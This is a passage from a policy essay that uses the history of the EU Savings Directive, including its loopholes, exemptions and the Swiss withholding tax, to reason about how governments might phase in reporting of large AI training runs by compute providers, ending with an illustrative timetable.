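Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem in a similar way. Governments would have to confirm that the declared uses of large clusters were true, and also that nobody was using undeclared chips. They propose six largely independent methods:

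- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data travelling between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- intelligence gathering

The last three could start relatively soon, but their success would depend on whether people told the truth or accidentally revealed secrets. The technical methods could give stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues think governments could probably get around them until there is much more research and testing.

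Al Ramiah and colleagues go further and propose a global register of chips, identity checks on buyers, and the power to stop training runs above a limit. They compare the retrospective checks to tax audits. Their system would require much more international agreement than an exchange of reports, because it is meant to let governments halt AI development as well as observe it.

Physical inspections need no new technology, but they are not foolproof. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to deceive inspectors after the real servers were shipped. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works.

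A counter inside each chip could eventually make false declarations harder. Nvidia's H100 chips already count operations, but the counters were designed to find faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take eighteen months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work had begun in 2026, they would not become common until about 2032 to 2034. Ansari warns that by then chip production may no longer be concentrated enough for a few governments to require them.

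## What the directive suggests for phasing in compute reporting

No current AI law in the EU, California, New York or Illinois requires compute providers to report their customers' training runs. Governments that wanted to collect and exchange such reports would have to decide whom to cover first, what to leave out, and what to offer countries that refused to take part. EU finance ministers settled the same questions for interest payments in 2003.

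Writers on AI have mostly looked to banks' duties against money laundering, not to the exchange of tax information. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, want the United States to make providers verify the identity of their largest customers and report the risky ones. Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, would also have providers keep records, check customers' claims and cut off customers who break the rules. Scholefield and colleagues (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, recommend customer checks and reporting duties for cloud providers as part of a proposed treaty. Ho and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, point to the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that monitors whether countries adopt its standards against money laundering.

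Of these works, the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* comes closest to discussing tax. It compares companies that exploit gaps between AI rules to merchants who docked a few miles along the coast to avoid a king's tax. None of the works seems to draw on the Savings Directive, so applying the directive's history to compute means reasoning by analogy, and nobody has tested the results.

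### How deposits differ from data centres

A saver could move €100,000 from Luxembourg to Singapore with one instruction to her bank, but nobody can move a data centre that easily. Nor can a small country become a centre for AI training just by passing a secrecy law, because it also needs chips and electricity. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, describes the possibilities for governing AI through compute as uneven around the world because they depend on which states host the hardware.

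Although the world's supply of compute is hard to move, a developer that rents its chips can move its work much more easily, because it doesn't have to move any hardware. The Canadian developer could train one model in Sweden and the next in a country without reporting, provided a data centre there has 20,000 accelerators available.

There are also far fewer providers capable of supporting frontier AI than there are banks, as Heim and colleagues note. EU tax offices exchanged more than four million records a year, whereas only a handful of models had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2026. With so few models, an official can telephone the company if a record has a misspelt name.

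Compute reports also serve a different purpose, which is to find dangerous projects. A tax office that learns of 80% of its residents' foreign interest can collect most of the tax, and it may recover some of the rest years later with penalties. An authority may still miss the one dangerous project even if it learns of 80% of large training runs, and the developer with the most to hide has the strongest reason to avoid being reported.

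Finally, regulators would have less time to revise compute reporting rules than the EU had to revise the directive. The EU took more than five years to adopt the Commission's proposal to close the directive's loopholes. If the compute used for leading models kept doubling every six months, as Ansari reports it has done, it would grow more than a thousandfold in that time.

### Work moves to whatever the rule leaves out

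Johannesen found that EU residents' Swiss deposits were already 18% below their expected path the day before the withholding tax began. But deposits are only a small part of what people keep in Swiss banks. Martínez-Toledano and Roussille (2024), in *Tax Evasion and the “Swiss Cheese” Regulation*, also looked at the securities held there, which make up about 90% of tax evaders' portfolios.

From 1999 to 2004, both foreign and Swiss customers held about half of their portfolios in assets that paid interest. Between October 2004, when Switzerland signed its savings agreement, and July 2005, when the tax began, the foreigners' share fell by 8 percentage points. The share for Swiss customers, who didn't have to pay the tax, stayed the same. By 2007 the shares were 30% for foreigners and 42% for the Swiss. The data don't separate EU customers from other foreigners, but if only EU customers behaved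 differently from the Swiss, their share must have fallen to about 17%.

This is much clearer evidence that savers switched products than the insurance figures from Andorra are. Martínez-Toledano and Roussille estimate that in 2013, after eight years of the tax, 73% of European wealth in Switzerland was still neither declared at home nor taxed under the directive.

The first version of a compute rule could leave similar gaps. If it covered only rented chips, developers could buy their own, so Heim and colleagues want a company's internal use to count as well. If it covered only large data centres, a developer could spread a run over several small ones. Scher and Thiergart think that groups of about 5,000 chips might together carry out a large run, and that anyone trying to evade a ban would probably work this way. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some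 customers split their transactions across days and accounts. Egan and Heim expect AI developers to do the same with compute.

Developers could also act before the rule began, by finishing a large run early or signing a long contract with a provider in a country outside the system. A government could deal with early runs by counting all compute used since the day it published its proposal, but long contracts are harder to prevent.

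A compute reporting rule might drive away very few customers and still lose the ones it was meant to find. Most AI developers probably have little reason to leave. Hidden savers lost 15% of their interest under the Savings Directive, while a report takes no money. A run that costs tens of millions of dollars also needs good chips and reliable power, and a developer would be foolish to give these up just to avoid a form. Honest savers likewise had no reason to leave Switzerland, since they could avoid the tax by letting the bank report them, and the money that left belonged largely to people who wanted secrecy. Egan and Heim similarly warn that if the United States acted alone, it could push the customers who most value privacy towards countries with weaker rules.

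### Identifying the real user from the start

Many savers left their money in Switzerland and put it in a company's name. The Swiss central bank publishes the home countries of the holders of *fiduciary deposits*, which Swiss banks place abroad for customers. Martínez-Toledano and Roussille found that EU residents directly held about 25% of these deposits before the tax and 15% in 2005. The share held by residents of non-EU countries that were not tax havens stayed the same.

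The EU had left out a rule that would have caught many of these companies, although banks often knew who owned them. It adopted one only in 2014 and never applied it. American authorities were even slower. According to Egan and Heim, regulators began requiring reports from banks in the early 1970s, but companies were not due to face a general requirement to tell the government who controlled them until 2024.

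Shell companies would work just as well against a compute threshold. The Canadian developer's two jobs together use 86.4 million accelerator-hours. If it set up six companies and had each rent 14.4 million hours, each would stay well below the 35 million hours at which a provider might raise a warning. An authority could receive reports on all six and still not notice that they were the same customer.

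Egan and Heim would have providers identify everyone who owns at least 25% of a customer or has substantial control over it, and look into any business that rents the chips out to others. But a company can train a model for a client that owns no part of the company, so providers should also ask who will control the finished model.

The main argument against doing this at once is that ministers might never have agreed to it. They kept the directive narrow partly to give banks simple rules, and a list of company types in dozens of countries would have complicated those rules. Look-through also fails when the person being reported on controls the reporting firm. Martínez-Toledano and Roussille warn that even under the CRS, a wealthy person can own a small private bank that is supposed to report on its owner. This arrangement is common and quite open in AI, where Google, for example, is both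 a developer and a compute provider.

Still, look-through should cost much less for compute than it did for savings. A bank may have a million customers, while a compute provider has only a few that can rent thousands of accelerators for months. These companies have already had to tell their own banks who owns them. According to Avellar and Grunewald, specialised software can also search company filings for hidden links to restricted buyers. Because there are so few large customers, a government could investigate some of them itself, as Egan and Heim suggest.

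### Missing information should count against the customer

*Council Directive 2003/48/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2003) required a bank that lacked information about an investment fund to make the assumption least favourable to the saver, so anyone who wanted a lower figure had to supply the missing information. A missing tax number had no such consequence, and tax offices complained for years about records they couldn't match.

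Assuming the worst could also let compute providers report a customer's operations without knowing its utilisation. Egan and Heim say a provider can easily work out a customer's total operations from the hours it bills, but without the utilisation it can calculate only a maximum. The Swedish provider could report that maximum, and the Canadian developer could then produce its logs to lower the figure. Heim and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a customer shows that it trained several small models instead of one large one.

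Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which providers would refuse to supply compute above the legal threshold to customers that won't say who they are. Baker and colleagues suggest that under an international agreement, others could presume that any party refusing to cooperate had broken the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. American export controls already contain a milder version. Avellar and Grunewald explain that if a sale raises "red flags", the exporter must ask questions and may not avoid learning the answers.

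Such presumptions can produce a lot of bad data. A company that runs a chatbot on 20,000 accelerators all year could perform at most 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations. If its provider had to assume that unexplained work was training, the company could appear to have trained a model with up to about six times the American threshold, even though it had trained nothing. British sale proceeds inflated the EU's figures for 2007 in much the same way.

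The presumption should therefore lead to a question before any penalty, and an honest customer must be able to answer easily without handing over its code. The presumption also helps only when information is missing. A developer that wants to hide a run would be better off giving the provider a false explanation than giving none, so the authority would still have to check some of the answers.

### Giving an exemption an end date

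Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg could delay reporting until competing countries had made their own commitments, and governments never met that condition. By contrast, most of the older bonds the directive had exempted came under its rules at the end of 2010, because Article 15 set that date.

A country with many data centres might similarly refuse to report its customers until its competitors did the same. The other governments could instead give it a three-year exemption that could be extended only by unanimous vote. Any one government could then end the exemption by voting against an extension, whereas under the Savings Directive a single government's vote was enough to prolong it.

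Luxembourg would probably have rejected such a deal in 2003, when ministers gave up the seven-year limit agreed at Feira to get the directive adopted. Its position was also reasonable, because a country that reports while its competitors don't may lose business, and a fixed date doesn't prevent this.

An end date therefore needs some pressure behind it. Luxembourg gave up its exemption after the United States threatened to tax payments to banks that refused to report. Egan and Heim suggest that the United States could ultimately enforce customer checks abroad by withholding chip exports, although they would try diplomacy first. Scher and Thiergart add that if export controls keep most AI chips in a few countries, fewer governments have to agree. FATCA used this kind of pressure, and the United States still sends other countries less information than it demands from them. A compute agreement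 that relied on American chips could end up just as one-sided.

### Widening the rules by timetable

The directive's text scheduled two increases in the withholding tax and a lower debt threshold for investment funds, and these took effect on time without another vote. All other changes had to wait for the Commission's regular reviews, and Austria and Luxembourg held up the resulting amendments for years.

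Ministers could have scheduled more changes in advance. They left the question of whether to cover structured notes to the first review. If the directive had instead said that income from notes with guaranteed capital would count as interest from 2009, Luxembourg would have had to win a vote to keep it out.

A compute reporting law could phase in who reports and what they report more easily than it could schedule changes to the reporting threshold. It could start with the largest providers and add smaller ones after two years, or start with customer totals and add the purpose of each large job later. The right threshold is much harder to set years ahead. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP because leading models keep growing. Egan and Heim point out that better training methods may justify a lower threshold, while better defences against AI risks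 could justify a higher one. A schedule written in 2026 could easily move the threshold in the wrong direction.

Governments can let a regulator adjust the compute threshold, as the AI Act lets the Commission do. They then don't have to guess future thresholds in advance, and no single government can veto a change, though some governments will not want to hand over that power. Governments also can't schedule a fix for a loophole that nobody has thought of yet.

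### What a narrow start can build

Although the directive missed most hidden wealth, it made governments build a working exchange. Tax offices agreed on a common file format, learned that they needed tax numbers, and gave up the right to refuse reports because of bank secrecy. The finance ministers who pressed Luxembourg in 2013 came from countries that had been exchanging these reports for almost eight years.

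Compute reporting would need much of the same groundwork. Governments would have to agree on how to identify a company across borders, which chips to count and how to express their output in a common unit. They would also need laws that let providers pass on confidential information. Egan and Heim note that American antitrust law may restrict what competing providers can tell each other about customers, so a duty to report to a public authority might be safer. Privacy law should be a smaller obstacle than it was for savings, according to Heim and colleagues, because the customers are companies and rules such as the EU's data protection law mainly protect individuals.

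Avellar and Grunewald make this argument about AI. They think checking chip exports, a fairly narrow task, would let governments test methods they might later need for a broader agreement.

Governments may also learn where a narrow rule fails. The University of Copenhagen's *Economist spots tax haven loophole in EU legislation* says Johannesen's research had a profound impact on the EU system. That seems too strong, since the Commission had proposed look-through in 2008, well before he published. His results more likely strengthened an argument officials were already making. In any case, the EU's problem after 2008 was that it couldn't act on what it had learned.

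If nobody enforces a narrow reporting rule at the start, companies may also get used to ignoring it. Egan and Heim report that American regulators ignored banks' failure to file reports from 1972 to 1985, and that few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, although customers also became more evasive. Another risk is that a government that receives reports every six months may wrongly believe it knows about all the large training runs. Martínez-Toledano and Roussille estimate that only about 8% of European wealth in Switzerland was declared or taxed under the directive in 2006. The share had risen to 27% by 2013, but they attribute the rise mainly to amnesties and other financial incentives.

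### A cap without names

A country that didn't want to name its compute customers might offer to control them itself. It could promise that nobody would use more than 10²⁶ FLOP in its data centres without a licence, and send other governments a yearly statement that all its customers had stayed below the cap. This would be equivalent to the withholding tax. Nobody appears to have proposed it as a substitute for reporting, but several proposals describe technology that could enforce the cap. Al Ramiah and colleagues want chips that stop after a set number of operations. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting how fast data can flow in and out of a small group of chips, so that the group can be used to answer users' questions but can't be efficiently combined with others for a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the hardware but wouldn't have to see any code.

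Offering governments a cap as an alternative to reporting could be attractive. A cap applies before a dangerous model exists, while a report may arrive months later. A cap would also protect trade secrets, and offering one might bring in a government that would otherwise refuse to join.

However, a cap without names would work less well than the withholding tax did, because splitting money between countries did not reduce the tax. If a saver split €8,000 of interest equally between banks in Luxembourg and Austria, each bank withheld 15% of €4,000, for a total of €1,200. One bank would have withheld the same amount. Neither country needed to know about the other account. But the Canadian developer's jobs in Sweden and Texas are each below the cap and together above it. Unless someone can tell that the two customers are the same, the developer can exceed the cap even if both governments enforce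 it perfectly.

The yearly statement also would not show who the customers were, what they had trained or whether anyone had actually checked. Germany at least received money from Luxembourg and could ask questions if the amount fell, whereas a government that received only an assurance would have nothing comparable to examine.

A better compromise would keep the names secret but let governments add up the totals. Egan and Heim mention *private set intersection*, a technique that lets two parties find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the others. They suggest it for compute providers, but governments could use it too. Sweden and the United States could discover a shared customer, add its hours together and exchange the name only if the total was above the limit. This would work only if both countries had identified the real customer, since a developer that used two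 unrelated shell companies would not appear on both lists.

The directive's voluntary disclosure could also carry over. Customers could apply to exceed the cap only if they let their provider report them by name. But governments would have to be careful about who could switch chips off. Baker and colleagues warn that verification tools that can also enforce rules are open to abuse, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any action.

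### Starting narrow or starting broad

The best argument for starting with narrow rules is that governments may agree to them. The directive needed fifteen votes and got them only by leaving out companies, insurance and dividends and by exempting three members from reporting. Narrow rules are also cheaper. Deloitte put the yearly cost of reporting individuals' interest at €114 million across most of the EU. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that banks worldwide spent $274 billion in 2022 on the far broader task of fighting all kinds of financial crime. A government that has never collected compute reports will also make mistakes, which do less harm when only twenty companies have to file.

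Those who favor broad reporting from the start can answer that the directive's early gaps mattered most. Savers found them before the directive took effect, and the EU did not begin exchanging data under rules that closed the main ones until 2017. If AI developers found similar gaps as early, the reports might become useful only after the danger had passed or the harm had been done. An exemption also gives those who benefit from it a reason to defend it, as Luxembourg's banks did.

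Both sides may be right about different parts of the rule. The directive covered many people but few kinds of ownership and income. It applied to a pensioner with €200 of interest but not to a millionaire who held an account through a Panamanian company. Martínez-Toledano and Roussille found that the wealth declared or taxed under the Swiss agreement belonged mostly to relatively small savers. Compute reporting could do the opposite by starting with very few customers, chosen only by how much compute they use, and covering them whether they rent chips, own them or act through another company. That would keep costs low without leaving an easy way to avoid reporting.

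### One possible sequence

The table sketches how a group of countries might introduce such a system. No source proposes this sequence, and the dates and amounts are illustrative. Hours are measured on an accelerator that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, so an hour on a chip twice as fast counts as two.

| Time | Step | Support from the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Day the governments publish the proposal | Compute used from now on counts towards the threshold | Foreign customers of Swiss banks changed their portfolios before the tax began |
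| After 6 months | Providers, and developers that own their chips, report every user above 35 million accelerator-hours in any 12 months, naming its owners and whoever will control the model | Savers put accounts in the names of Panamanian companies |
| Also after 6 months | If utilisation is unknown, the report assumes 100%; customers that hide their owners can't go above the threshold | Banks could complete reports on funds by assuming the worst, but missing tax numbers had no consequence |
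| After 12 months | Governments exchange the reports automatically in a common format; exempt countries enforce a cap and compare customer lists privately | A limited exchange built formats and legal authority |
| After 2 years | The reporting threshold falls to 10 million hours | The scheduled changes to tax rates and funds took effect on time |
| After 3 years | Exemptions end unless every member votes to extend them | The exemption from reporting had no end date and outlasted every attempt to end it by agreement |

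At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million accelerator-hours. Under the first threshold, a developer could hide it by splitting it between two customers that appeared unrelated. Under the second, it would need at least seven, and each additional company or provider gives somebody another chance to notice. The lower threshold would still spare most businesses, since it takes about 1,140 accelerators running all year to supply 10 million hours. The change should take effect automatically, but the regulator should be able to postpone or reverse it if the reports turn out to be useless.

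The directive's common starting date protected each government from losing customers to another, but it let any of them delay the rest. A compute reporting system could instead start on a fixed date with a few countries that host most of the hardware and let others join later. This would be quicker, and the fixed date would keep a small country from using its signature to bargain, though the first members might lose some customers in the meantime.

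Someone would also have to check that members collected proper reports. The Commission noticed the apparent gaps in Britain's reports only years later, from central bank statistics. Egan and Heim propose eventually setting up an organisation like the Financial Action Task Force, which publishes a list of countries with inadequate safeguards and asks its members to take extra care with customers from those countries. The new organisation's inspectors could compare the compute hours that providers reported with the number of chips in their data centres. If a provider had 100,000 accelerators and its records accounted for only 60,000, the inspectors could start by asking about the other 40,000.
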